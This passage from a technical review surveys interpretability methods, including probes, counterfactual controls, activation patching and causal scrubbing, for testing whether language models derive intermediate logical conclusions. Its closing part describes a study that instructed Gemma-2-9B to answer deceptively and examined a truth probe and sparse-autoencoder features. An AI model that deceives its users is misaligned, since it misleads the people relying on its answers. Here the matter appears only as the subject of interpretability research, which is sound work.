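Models are similarly insensitive to contradictory facts. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models and found that those trained only to follow instructions almost never recognised inconsistent premises. They usually gave the answer that the valid-looking chain led to. Models trained for reasoning noticed contradictions more often, though still unreliably. The benchmark counts only an abstention as correct. This is stricter than classical logic, in which a contradiction implies every statement, so the chain is still valid. The errors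 therefore show that the models failed to notice a conflict, but not that they failed to derive the conclusion.

### When the probe can combine the facts and rules itself

If a probe fails on counterfactual pairs, we learn that its earlier success didn't require information about which facts hold. Success is harder to interpret, because a sufficiently capable probe could recover the facts and the rules from the activations and work out the answer itself.

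Using a linear probe reduces this worry but doesn't remove it. As the four inequalities showed, a weighted sum can't get the whole table right if the network stores the fact and the query separately, so if a linear probe succeeds, the network must have mixed them in some way beyond adding them. But with enough dimensions, a weighted sum of a random network's mixtures can also fit many patterns, so the untrained baseline is as necessary here as in the earlier studies. Experimenters can also patch activations between the two prompts to see whether the answer changes accordingly, or keep the text fixed and change the rules of inference.

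Another solution is to avoid training the probe on provability. Vompa and Tammet did this with models that had learned to judge whether a query follows from a theory. These models already have a readout for provability, because their last step compares the final hidden state at the query with one direction for "provable" and another for "unprovable". Vompa and Tammet applied the same comparison to other tokens and earlier layers.

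Hidden states in different layers use different coordinates, so they first had to align them. If $H^{(\ell)}$ is a table of hidden states at layer $\ell$, with one row per token, and $H^{(L)}$ is the corresponding table for the last layer, they looked for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the two closest together:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert H^{(\ell)} R - H^{(L)} \rVert_F$$

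The subscript *F* means that the distance is the square root of the sum of all squared differences. This method, called Procrustes alignment, uses a sample of hidden states but no information about which statements are provable. The alignment preserves all distances and angles within a layer, so it can't perform a deduction that the network hasn't performed.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Give the model a theory, such as the facts 0 and 2 with the rules "0 and 2 imply 4" and "4 implies 3", and the query 3.
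2. Take the hidden state at any token, for example the 4 in the first rule, and rotate it into the coordinates of the last layer.
3. Compare it with the model's directions for "provable" and "unprovable".
4. Check the verdict against a logic solver that uses forward chaining.

The intermediate conclusion 4 already appears in the prompt as part of a rule, so we can get a hidden state for it without asserting it. The rules also contain symbols that don't follow from the facts, so the probe has to separate provable from unprovable statements, which Zhong and colleagues' probes never had to do.

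The models had between 8 and 128 layers. For problems that require up to six rounds of forward chaining, the F1 of these verdicts across the whole prompt rose with the number of layers. Vompa and Tammet plot the rise but don't give the values. Accuracy on the query also rose. The next table gives this accuracy for problems with levels and up to 30 symbols, both when the model answers directly and when it first writes out its steps.

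| Layers | Direct, depth 0–6 | With written steps, depth 0–6 | Direct, depth 7–12 | With written steps, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

Depth here means the number of rounds forward chaining takes to reach the query or, for unprovable queries, to run out of new conclusions. The researchers balanced the training data by this measure, so depth doesn't reveal the answer.

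This is better evidence of derivation than a recovered chain, because the label depends on the facts and the probe didn't learn it from examples. It still falls short of a test on counterfactual pairs. The team used its pairs to train the models rather than to score the probe, and most of those pairs differ in their rules. Some verdicts are also easy to get right, because a stated fact is provable by definition and every token the models receive is marked as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query. Detecting facts probably doesn't explain why the F1 rises with more layers, since a shallow model can detect them too. But without separate scores for derived conclusions and unprovable symbols, we can't tell how often the verdicts depend on combining facts with rules.

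The training also encouraged forward chaining, because the models learned to write out its steps as well as to answer directly. Without the written steps, extra layers didn't help. Accuracy on the shallower problems with levels was 65.6% for 8 layers, 53.9% for 16 and 61.6% for 32. Every token in the problem could attend to every other, including later ones, which is impossible in an ordinary left-to-right language model. So the study shows that a transformer can acquire verdicts that depend on the facts throughout a prompt, but not that general language models have them. When Vompa and Tammet asked open models of about 30 billion parameters to answer similar problems directly, accuracy was around 50% from depth two onwards, although Qwen3 scored above 90% when it wrote out its steps.

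The models may not always chain forwards either. Another way to shorten a proof is to combine rules first. From A → B, B → C, C → D and D → E, one round of combination gives A → C and C → E, and a second gives A → E, so four steps take two rounds. When every rule had a single condition, the eight-layer model usually became confident of its answer after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers, where $\delta$ is the depth, as expected if it combined rules this way. When every rule had three conditions, it took about $\delta$ layers, as forward chaining would. Hou and colleagues could not tell these two routes apart in the running example. A model that combines rules could correctly conclude that Erin is white, and change its answer when she is young instead of cold, without representing that she is rough.

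## Keeping the text and changing the rules of inference

A probe that gets counterfactual pairs right may still have derived the answers itself. One way to check is to train a second probe on the same activations, using labels that follow from the same text under different rules of inference. If the activations only record the text and the first probe learned to interpret it, the second should learn a different interpretation about equally well. If the network has already worked out what follows under the normal rules, the new labels are harder to learn, because the activations partly encode the solution to a different problem.

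Jin and Rinard (2024) developed this test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* for computer programs, where an experimenter can redefine a command without changing the text.

### A robot and its unseen steps

They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers. Their programs use five commands: move, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. The programs have no loops or conditions, so every command produces exactly one new state of the grid.

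Each of the 500,000 training texts contained five pairs of grids, each pair showing the robot's world before and after running the same program, followed by the program itself, a random sequence of six to ten commands. The model learned only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Like "Erin is rough" in the running example, each intermediate grid follows from the text but never appears in it. To look for these grids, Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden states while it wrote its programs, averaged them over the layers, and trained probes to predict three things after each command: the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faces, and whether an obstacle is in front of it. They call the geometric mean of the three accuracies semantic content. It was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with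 one hidden layer and 82.3% for a probe with two.

Over the second half of training, these scores rose closely with the share of correct programs. Memory of the training texts can't fully explain these scores. Apart from the starting grids, those texts show only grids produced by at least six commands, yet the largest probe identified the robot's direction 87% to 89% of the time after one to five commands.

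### One program with three meanings

What Jin and Rinard call the syntactic-record hypothesis is that the hidden states contain only the starting grids and the list of commands, and that the probe learns to follow the commands. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't test this. Random labels would bear no relation to the commands, so a probe with a perfect record of the program would fail on them too. The comparison needs labels that follow from the same record by different rules, which the researchers obtained as follows:

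1. Reassign the meanings of the commands.
2. Run the model's programs again from the same starting grids, with the new meanings, and note the new states.
3. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the original hidden states.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of the original probe.

They used two alternative meanings:

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
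| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |

A robot that faces north and runs "turnRight, move" with no obstacles nearby ends up one square east, facing east. Under the flipped meaning, it ends up one square west, facing west, and under the adversarial meaning, it ends up one square north, facing west.

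Jin and Rinard set two conditions for a proper control. The alternative semantics may reassign existing operations but not add new ones, and it must not change how commands combine into a program. A probe that interprets a record would then have the same kind of task as before.

The results for the current state at the end of training were as follows, in percent:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
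|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The alternatives also scored lower for states one or two commands earlier or later. Jin and Rinard concluded that the probe's own learning doesn't explain all of the original score, and that the unexplained part is statistically significant. They took this to refute the hypothesis that a model trained only to predict the next token doesn't model what programs mean.

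The size of a gap does not measure how much the model has derived. Without obstacles, the flipped path is a mirror image of the original, so a probe that finds the original state in the activations can nearly calculate the flipped state from it. The gap can therefore be small even if the model has worked out everything. A powerful probe narrows the gap further because it can compute more of the state itself under either meaning.

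The comparison can expose a misleading score. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every problem with nine pickMarker commands. The semantic content score was high because the probe had almost nothing to learn, but the gap between the original and flipped meanings disappeared.

### Were the alternatives equally hard?

In the main experiment, the prompt includes the "after" grids, which come from running programs with the original meaning. This favours the original meaning, because a probe can get some information from those grids about where the robot is going. To see how much this matters, Jin and Rinard replaced the "after" grids with empty ones and had the model process the original random programs instead of its own.

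For the state one command back, the linear probe's flip gap fell from 4.5 points to 0.7, and the largest probe's fell from 1.7 to 0.1. The largest probe still scored 82.5% on the original meaning, so the gap didn't shrink because there was nothing left to decode. Much of the flip gap therefore seems to depend on the "after" grids, although the prompts in this test were also unlike anything in the training data.

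The adversarial gap remained, at 9.1 points for the linear probe and 4.8 for the largest. But the adversarial meaning makes the robot's direction harder to track, because four of the five commands change it, compared with two under the normal meaning. Someone who knew the direction before a random command, but not which command came next, could guess the new direction correctly 60% of the time under the normal meaning and 40% under the adversarial one. This difference would matter for direction, where the gap was largest. After two commands, with the "after" grids hidden, the gap was 25.35 points for direction, 3.58 for position and 0.97 for obstacles.

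This objection applies even more to the first version of the study, Jin and Rinard's *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They used a linear probe only for the direction, and tested only one alternative meaning, which they later called adversarial. They chose it to be as distinct as possible from the original, and argued that a lower score for any permitted alternative was enough to reject the syntactic record as an explanation. That would follow only if the alternative were no harder to work out from the record.

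### Latent causal probing

Jin and Rinard (2024) address the problem of a fair comparison in a later paper, *Latent Causal Probing*. In an appendix, they acknowledge both weaknesses of the earlier experiment, the harder adversarial task and the visible "after" grids. Their framework treats the intermediate states as latent variables, which help to generate the training text but don't appear in it. They ask how much of a probe's accuracy comes from what the model learned about those variables.

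Let $a(m, \ell)$ be the probe's accuracy when the model learned from text generated under meaning $m$ and the probe's labels follow meaning $\ell$. Let $N$ be the normal meaning and $R$ the alternative. The earlier experiment measured $a(N,N) - a(N,R)$, which compares two sets of labels on one model. The quantity of interest is

$$a(N,N) - a(R,N)$$

which compares two models on one set of labels. If the probe did all the work, it should do so equally well on either model, and the difference would be zero. Measuring it directly means training another model from the start under the other meaning, which Jin and Rinard call prohibitively expensive for large pretrained models.

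They show that the cheaper comparison is enough if the alternative is a "valid baseline", which requires

$$a(R,R) \ge a(N,N), \qquad a(N,R) \ge a(R,N)$$

In words, the alternative must be no harder than the original, both when the model's training matches the probe's labels and when it doesn't. If the experiment then finds that $a(N,N) > a(N,R)$, it follows that

$$a(N,N) > a(N,R) \ge a(R,N)$$

so the model's training must have contributed something. The other condition gives the same result for a model trained under the alternative.

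Both conditions refer to accuracies on the model that nobody has trained, so experimenters have to argue for them from the structure of the task. The argument is easy for the flip, because left and right play the same role in Karel and swapping them makes nothing harder. But the flip is so close to the original that swapping only left and right produced gaps of around zero in the later study. A clearly fair alternative may therefore be too similar to the original to reveal anything, and one that is different enough may be harder.

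The framework also separates states that the training text determines from states it leaves open. An intermediate grid is "free" if the text is compatible with two accounts of what a command does that imply different grids, and "bound" if all accounts under consideration agree on it. Training a probe on bound states and testing it on free ones shows whether the model's representation extends to cases its training did not settle. On the robot task, Jin and Rinard again concluded that the model represents the intermediate states, and found that its representations generalise to new sequences of actions. Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), brings both methods together.

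### Reading the rules backward

One can apply the same design to logic problems by keeping every sentence and reversing the direction of inference. The following example is an illustration, not a published experiment.

Keep the four rules about Erin, but let the fact be "Erin is rough". By rule 2, she is white. Now read every arrow backward, so that "if someone is cold then they are rough" allows the step from "rough" to "cold". Erin is then cold, by rule 1, and nothing implies that she is white. The words are the same and so is every link between the sentences. In the matrix notation used earlier, the provable attributes change from the nonzero entries of $f + fA + fA^2 + \dots$ to those of

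$$f + fA^\top + f(A^\top)^2 + \dots$$

where $A^\top$ is $A$ with its rows and columns exchanged.

The experimenter gives a model many such theories and uses a logic program to label each statement under both readings. The experimenter then trains two probes on the same activations, one to predict the normal labels and the other the reversed labels, and tests both on new rule graphs.

The choice of statements matters more than it may seem. With only "white" and "cold" in the data, the reversed label would always be the opposite of the normal one. A network that had worked out the normal answers and nothing else would then give the reversed probe a perfect score, because the probe would only need to change a sign. The data should contain all four combinations in equal numbers:

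| Facts about Erin | Statement | Normal reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| rough | Erin is white | follows | doesn't follow |
| rough | Erin is cold | doesn't follow | follows |
| cold, white | Erin is rough | follows | follows |
| rough | Erin is tall | doesn't follow | doesn't follow |

Knowing the normal answer then doesn't help predict the reversed one, so the reversed probe would score 50% if the activations contained only normal verdicts. This avoids the weakness of the flip in Karel, where one answer was nearly a mirror image of the other.

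A rule with two conditions becomes easier to apply when read backward. "If someone is young and round then they are kind" would become "if someone is kind then they are young and round", which requires only one known attribute. A fairer reversal would exchange the conclusion with just one condition, giving "if someone is kind and round then they are young". Adding a twin of every theory, with the same exchange made in the text of each rule, makes the logic of the two readings equal over the whole dataset, because the reversed reading of each theory is the normal reading of its twin.

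### Interpreting the two scores

If a probe decodes both readings with equal accuracy, and well above the untrained baseline, it gives no evidence that the model derived anything. The activations may record the rules in a form that a probe can follow in either direction. The model may still have derived the normal answer, but a strong probe could work from the recorded rules instead of that answer, so weaker probes are more informative here.

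A high score for the normal reading and a score near 50% for the reversed one would be much better evidence of derivation, because a neutral record of the sentences should support both readings. The activations would have to be organised in a way that favours inference from condition to conclusion, although this could still fall short of a full proof. For instance, the network might have composed the links in the right direction, while the probe checks which fact starts the chain. It would help to combine the two designs by also testing the normal probe on counterfactual pairs.

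If neither reading can be decoded, the result doesn't count for or against the syntactic-record hypothesis. The model may not have the information, it may store it at a position the probe doesn't read, or the probe may be too weak. A third probe could test whether the stored links can be decoded from the same activations, for example that rule 1 mentions "cold" and "rough". If that fails too, the experimenter has probably looked in the wrong place.

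### Word order and left-to-right attention

Two inferences can be equally hard logically but not equally hard for a language model. In "if someone is rough then they are white", the condition comes first, so a left-to-right model has read both the fact and the condition by the time it reaches "white". Its hidden state there can contain the conclusion that Erin is white. When the model reaches "cold" in rule 1, it has not yet read that the rule is about being rough, so no left-to-right model could have the reversed conclusion at that word, even if training had taught it to read rules backward. A probe that reads the hidden states at attribute words would therefore find a gap that comes partly from word order.

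Both probes should instead read a position after the whole theory. Writing half of the rules with the conclusion first, as in "someone is white if they are rough", also helps. If the probe for the normal reading does better only when the condition comes first, word order is the more likely cause. An untrained network with the same attention pattern would show how much of the gap arises without learning.

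Training a second model would deal with word order and logical difficulty together. It would see the same theories, but its correct answers would follow the reversed rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on the ordinary model the normal probe scores 90% and the reversed probe 70%. If the scores on the second model are 70% and 90%, the advantage has moved with the training. If they are again 90% and 70%, the reversed labels are simply harder to decode. One can summarise the four scores as

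$$[a(N,N) - a(N,R)] + [a(R,R) - a(R,N)]$$

A fixed handicap for one set of labels cancels out of this sum. The sum can be rearranged as the effect that training has on the normal labels plus the effect it has on the reversed ones, and latent causal probing is meant to measure these two effects.

This is practical for small models. Jin and Rinard needed about eight days on a single graphics processor for theirs. Vompa and Tammet's transformers would suit the experiment well because every token can attend to every other, so word order favors neither reading. For a large pretrained model, fine-tuning a copy on reversed answers would take less computation, but the copy would start with everything it had learned about the ordinary use of "if", so a failure to reverse the gap would be hard to interpret.

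No published study appears to have applied this design to deduction in natural language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) reports a related experiment on code, which examines answers instead of activations. Its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, supplies formal rules in the prompt for what a program's symbols do, then changes those rules while keeping the program the same. The paper's title states its conclusion. A logic version could tell the model that "if A then B" means "A follows from B" in this puzzle, and probe it with and without the instruction. If the answers followed the instruction and the gap between the probes reversed, that would be strong evidence that the activations reflect the rules the model applies. If the model ignored the instruction, the experiment would provide little evidence about its normal reasoning.

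### A favoured meaning and the model's answer

Even a fair comparison with a large gap shows only that the activations fit the normal meaning better than the altered one. The model's answer may still depend on something else. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard says of the robot study that it is an open question whether the language model uses its internal model of the grid to solve the problem, and that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question".

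Other work shows that the value decoded from a model can differ from the value it gives as its answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed six models that had to follow a variable's value through a Python program. When a model gave the wrong value, the probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as chance. However, the recovered value was often the model's second choice, and the probe did not beat the output probabilities of any of the six models. So the right value had some influence on the output but did not determine the answer.

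*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could decode the digits carried from one column to the next in arithmetic, with accuracy that was stable across layers. But pushing the hidden states along the probes' directions failed to change the carries correctly. The models may use the carries in some other form or not use them at all, and we can't determine which from the probes' accuracy.

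## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A value that a probe can decode may play little or no part in producing the model's answer, as with the carried digits just described. To find out whether the model uses the value, experimenters have to change something inside the network and see how the output changes. The two main methods are ablation, which removes a component of the network, and activation patching, which replaces an activation with the one the network computed for a different prompt.

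### Removing and replacing activations

In an ablation, the experimenter disables one component and leaves the rest of the network running. Common methods are setting an attention head's output to zero, replacing it with its average over many prompts, and blocking attention from one position to another. If the answers get worse, the network needed something from that component, but the ablation doesn't show what. Hou and colleagues' pruning of GPT-2's heads had this limitation.

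Patching is more specific, because the replacement comes from a prompt that differs in a known way. With the counterfactual pair about Erin, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the donor prompt, in which Erin is young, and save its activations.
2. Run it on the receiving prompt, in which Erin is cold, and note its answer to "Erin is white".
3. Run the receiving prompt again, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the later layers compute from there.
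4. Check whether the answer has moved from "true" towards "false".

Researchers often measure the move by the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, which also registers changes too small to flip the answer.

What a swap can show depends on where the experimenter makes it. Suppose the facts come first in the prompt. One option is to replace the hidden state at "cold" in the fact, at the start of the network. Another is to replace the hidden state at "rough" in rule 1, in a middle layer, where a model that chains forward could have recorded that Erin is rough. Four idealised models would respond as follows:

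| How the model answers | Swap at the fact | Swap at "rough" |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the facts | stays "true" | stays "true" |
| Compares the fact with the query at the end | becomes "false" | stays "true" |
| Combines the rules into cold → white, then applies the result | becomes "false" | stays "true" |
| Chains forward through "Erin is rough" | becomes "false" | becomes "false" |

The swap at the fact provides little new information. Replacing the vector for "cold" with the vector for "young" before the first layer is the same as editing the prompt, so any model that answers both prompts correctly must change its answer. Swapping the last hidden state at the last position must also change the answer, because that state determines the output. Patching is informative only between these two points, where it can show which positions and layers the fact's influence passes through.

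The swap at "rough" could change the answer either because the state records the conclusion that Erin is rough or because it contains a copy of the fact, which the swap would also replace. Experimenters can help distinguish these explanations by using several donor prompts, each of which differs from the receiving prompt in only one respect.

### A quotient the output does not read

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used this method on an arithmetic task whose intermediate steps are easy to write down. They trained small transformers to find one digit of a number written in another base. Given a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, the model has to output

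$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*. For *N* = 255 and *B* = 16, the answer is 15 at position 0, 15 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. The numbers went up to 999 and the bases from 2 to 30. Three ten-layer networks, trained separately, averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

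The formula suggests a procedure: compute $B^D$, divide *N* by it, round down and take the remainder. Linear probes found each of these quantities in the hidden states. The table gives the best score for each as R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe accounts for. The last column gives the score of a linear prediction from *N*, *B* and *D* themselves. (The layers count from 0.)

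| Quantity | Where it was easiest to decode | R², probe | R², raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | at the token for *D*, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | at the token for *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | at the token for *D*, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | at an output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The quantities appear in the order the procedure would compute them. But the intermediate ones were already substantially decodable in untrained networks, in some cases nearly as well as after training. At the token for *D*, training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect score for $B^D$, but at most about a third of the gap for the two quotients.

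To test whether the output depended on these quantities, Darade and Thorat patched what the output positions could read from the token for *D*. In every layer, they replaced it with its counterpart from a donor prompt and left the rest of the computation alone. Each prompt had three donors, all with answers different from its own.

| The donor differs in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
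| *N* | 100% | 0% |
| *B* | 100% | 0% |
| *D* | 0% | 99.84% |

The output positions read from this token which digit the prompt had asked for. They did not read a quotient from it, since a donor with a different *N* or *B* did not change the answer.

Ablations supported the same conclusion. Blocking this route from layer 2 onwards lowered accuracy only to 91.04%, even though it blocked every read of the states where the quotients were easiest to decode. Blocking it from layer 1 onwards lowered accuracy to 35.06%. The researchers also found a small set of attention connections that kept 93.40% accuracy without the others. In this set, *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output mostly by separate paths.

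Darade and Thorat conclude only that the route from *D* to the output does not carry the intermediate quantities that the probes found at *D*. They did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the network may still do something like the division at those positions.

The training procedure may partly explain the result. The researchers shuffled the order of the three inputs during training, and in these left-to-right models the state at *D* can't contain a quotient when *N* or *B* comes later. A network that relied on finding the quotient there would have failed on those orderings. A network that always saw *D* last might have used it. The experiment still shows that a probe can decode a quantity almost perfectly, at a plausible place and in a plausible order, even when the output doesn't depend on the quantity stored there. The in-context graphs that Lepori and colleagues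 called inert suggested something similar, but nobody had traced what the model used instead in those experiments.

### Heads that find a rule and a fact

Other interventions have found that models use the parts of a logic problem largely as a proof requires. Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, studied pretrained language models on problems like this one: A or B implies C; D implies E; A is true, B is false and D is true; what is the truth value of C? Solved examples in the prompt taught the models to answer with a short proof that begins with the fact it needs, here "A is true". The researchers examined the model just before it wrote its first word. To write "A", it must already have chosen the right rule and fact.

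They patched attention heads between prompts that asked about C and prompts that asked about E. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, this led them to thirteen heads of four kinds, which act roughly in this order:

1. **Rule-locating heads** work at the variable in the question and attend to the rule that has it as its conclusion. One of them put more than 85% of its attention there.
2. **Mover heads** carry this information to the last position of the prompt.
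3. **Fact-processing heads** attend from there to the facts. One gave the correct fact about 60% of its attention to the problem.
4. **Decision heads** attend to the variable that the model should write first.

Attention patterns alone would be weak evidence for these roles, so the team tested them with more specific swaps. One swapped the positions of the two rules, which doesn't change the answer. Rule-locating heads should find a rule by matching their search vector against the vectors $k_j$ at its position. When the team patched in those vectors from the reordered prompt, the model's preference for the right answer fell, as expected if the heads were now finding the wrong rule.

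The other test used a pair of prompts with the same rules and question. In the first, A was true and B false; in the second, this was reversed, so the first word of the proof should change from "A" to "B". The team replaced vectors in one run with those from the other and scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete switch to the other prompt's answer. In Mistral-7B, replacing the vectors that the fact-processing heads use to recognise facts scored about 0.34, far more than for any other group of heads. Replacing the search vector of one decision head scored about 0.28. The model's choice therefore depends on which fact is true, partly through the heads that the team had already identified, but both scores are well below 1, so other parts of the model may also contribute.

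To test whether the thirteen heads in Gemma-2-9B were enough, Hong and colleagues froze all the rest at their activations from the other question. The model still preferred the correct first word 94% as strongly as normal. With every head frozen, it preferred the other question's answer as strongly as it normally preferred the right one. Freezing any one of the four kinds of head among the thirteen, along with the rest, removed most or all of the effect.

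This shows much more than a probe can. The heads use the question to find the rule, then use the rule to find the fact, which is backward chaining over a single rule. They do most of this only after the model has processed the question, which the researchers call lazy. But a problem with one rule has no intermediate conclusion, and the word the researchers analysed names a premise from the prompt. The circuit therefore explains how the model selects a rule and a fact, a task at which Hou and colleagues' probe largely failed in larger theories. It doesn't show what the model would do with a second rule, and the researchers leave longer chains to future work.

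### Two-step problems and several model families

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went further. It covered eleven kinds of logical rule, problems with one and two steps, and four models (two sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). The models had to give the truth value without writing out any steps.

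Their patching experiments used pairs of prompts that differ in one fact. For example, if A is true, B is false and C is defined as "not A or not B", then C is true. If B is true instead, C is false. The team copied single hidden states from the first prompt into the second and measured how far the answer moved back toward true. In early layers, copying had the most effect at the truth value in the changed fact. In middle layers it had the most effect at the last token of the logical expression, and in late layers at the last token of the question.

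Two of these three results were almost inevitable. The team used only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, so restoring the fact early or the last state late had to restore the answer. The middle result is the informative one because it shows that the fact's influence collects at the end of the expression, where the model has read both the fact and the formula that applies to it.

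In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced all the activations for the facts, the expression or the question with an average, one layer at a time. Again, the facts mattered most in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. This pattern stayed the same when they put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text.

Hidden states at the facts also kept some influence in late layers, and this influence was stronger for harder kinds of problem, with an average correlation of 0.449. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the model going back to its premises when it can't compress them into one pass. But the effect shows only that the premises still matter, not what the model does with them.

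The evidence for specialised heads varies by model. The team measured the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, ablating 64 heads that retrieve facts lowered this difference by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads with no assigned role raised it by 0.04. In Mistral, ablating heads with no assigned role also hurt performance a lot. Llama's accuracy fell from 60.2% to about 55% when the team ablated eight heads and hardly changed when they ablated more. Its results therefore don't distinguish the roles either.

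The researchers also state three limits:

- They did not determine what the feed-forward parts of each layer compute. These parts transform each position separately and may be where "not A or not B" gets its value.
- Their problems were short and symbolic, with at most two steps.
- They studied only pairs that the model got right. With the facts first, these made up about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3, but only 38% for Llama and 35% for Mistral.

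The stages are also parts of the prompt, not steps of a proof. In a two-step problem, a model that carries out the proof should first work out an intermediate value and then use it. But a network that carried the original facts to the end of the expression and evaluated everything there at once would produce the same sequence of facts, expression and question. To tell the two apart, one would have to swap the intermediate value itself.

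### One level of a tree per layer

A small network gives the clearest example of a model that both computes intermediate results and uses them. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in trees. Each prompt listed the edges of a sixteen-node tree, then a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

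Finding the path from the root to the goal resembles the simplest kind of logic problem. The root corresponds to the stated fact, the goal to the query, and each edge to a rule with one condition. To choose the first step from the root, the model has to determine which branch leads to the goal before it writes anything.

The network works backward from the goal. In the first layer, it copies the start of each edge into the hidden state at the edge's end, and copies the goal to the last position in the prompt. In each later layer, an attention head at the last position attends to the edge that ends in the node the network has reached, and copies that edge's starting node to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. With the remaining five layers, the network can trace back at most five edges.

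The team tested this account with a method called causal scrubbing, which uses swaps that should make no difference. If the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell - 1$ edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node at that place, however much they differ elsewhere. The researchers swapped these outputs and calculated how much of the network's performance survived:

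$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average prediction error, and "random" means a model that gives every token the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, the result was close to 100%.

Causal scrubbing can reject explanations that ordinary patching would leave open. If a head had passed on anything else about its tree that the network needed, the swap would have disrupted the answer. The result therefore supports the claim that each head supplies one particular node and the next head continues from it. In the running example, the equivalent would be swapping in the state for "Erin is rough" from a prompt in which she is rough for a different reason, and finding that the answer stays the same.

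For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions whose own content it no longer needs, such as commas. A linear probe recovered these partial paths with an F1 of 92.82. Replacing the stored states with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four edges, very little effect on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. The network therefore used what the probe had found, but only on the problems that needed it. The network also has a cruder fallback, which raises the probability of any child that isn't a dead end.

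The task is easier than it may appear, because every node in a tree has only one parent and a search from the goal never has to choose between edges. In a logic problem, several rules can share a conclusion, and a rule can have two conditions. The researchers limited their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root, and they don't claim that large language models use the same mechanism. Still, the study shows that a transformer can learn to derive intermediate results in successive layers, so there's no general reason to assume that a decodable proof graph only records the text.

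### Backup routes and unnatural states

Interventions can also mislead, because a swap may have no effect if the network has the same information elsewhere. A model might record in both rule 1 and rule 2 that Erin is rough, and replacing one record would then leave the answer unchanged. Hong and colleagues ran into this problem in Mistral, where patching single heads missed some that they found when they patched whole groups.

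Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later parts of a network can also partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies between inputs. They describe similar compensation in the brains of mice that were planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, the area's activity quickly returned to its normal pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover before the planning period ended. An experimenter who had silenced only one side might have underestimated how much the area mattered.

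Darade and Thorat's null results are less open to this objection than most. Donors with a different *D* changed nearly every answer through the same route, so the swap itself worked.

A swap may have an effect because it puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. Both setting a head to zero and patching can do this. For example, a run that combines a hidden state from "Erin is young" with other states from "Erin is cold" contains a contradiction that neither prompt has. Ablating unassigned heads in Mistral caused damage, which shows why experimenters need random controls. Zhong and colleagues' steering towards the correct graph did not have them.

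Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a more careful test, though on factual statements instead of logic. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and used an existing probe that separates true statements from false ones. They then decomposed the model's hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each state as a sum of features from a list of 16,384, most of which are zero for any given state.

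One ranking ordered the features by how closely they align with the probe, and another by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

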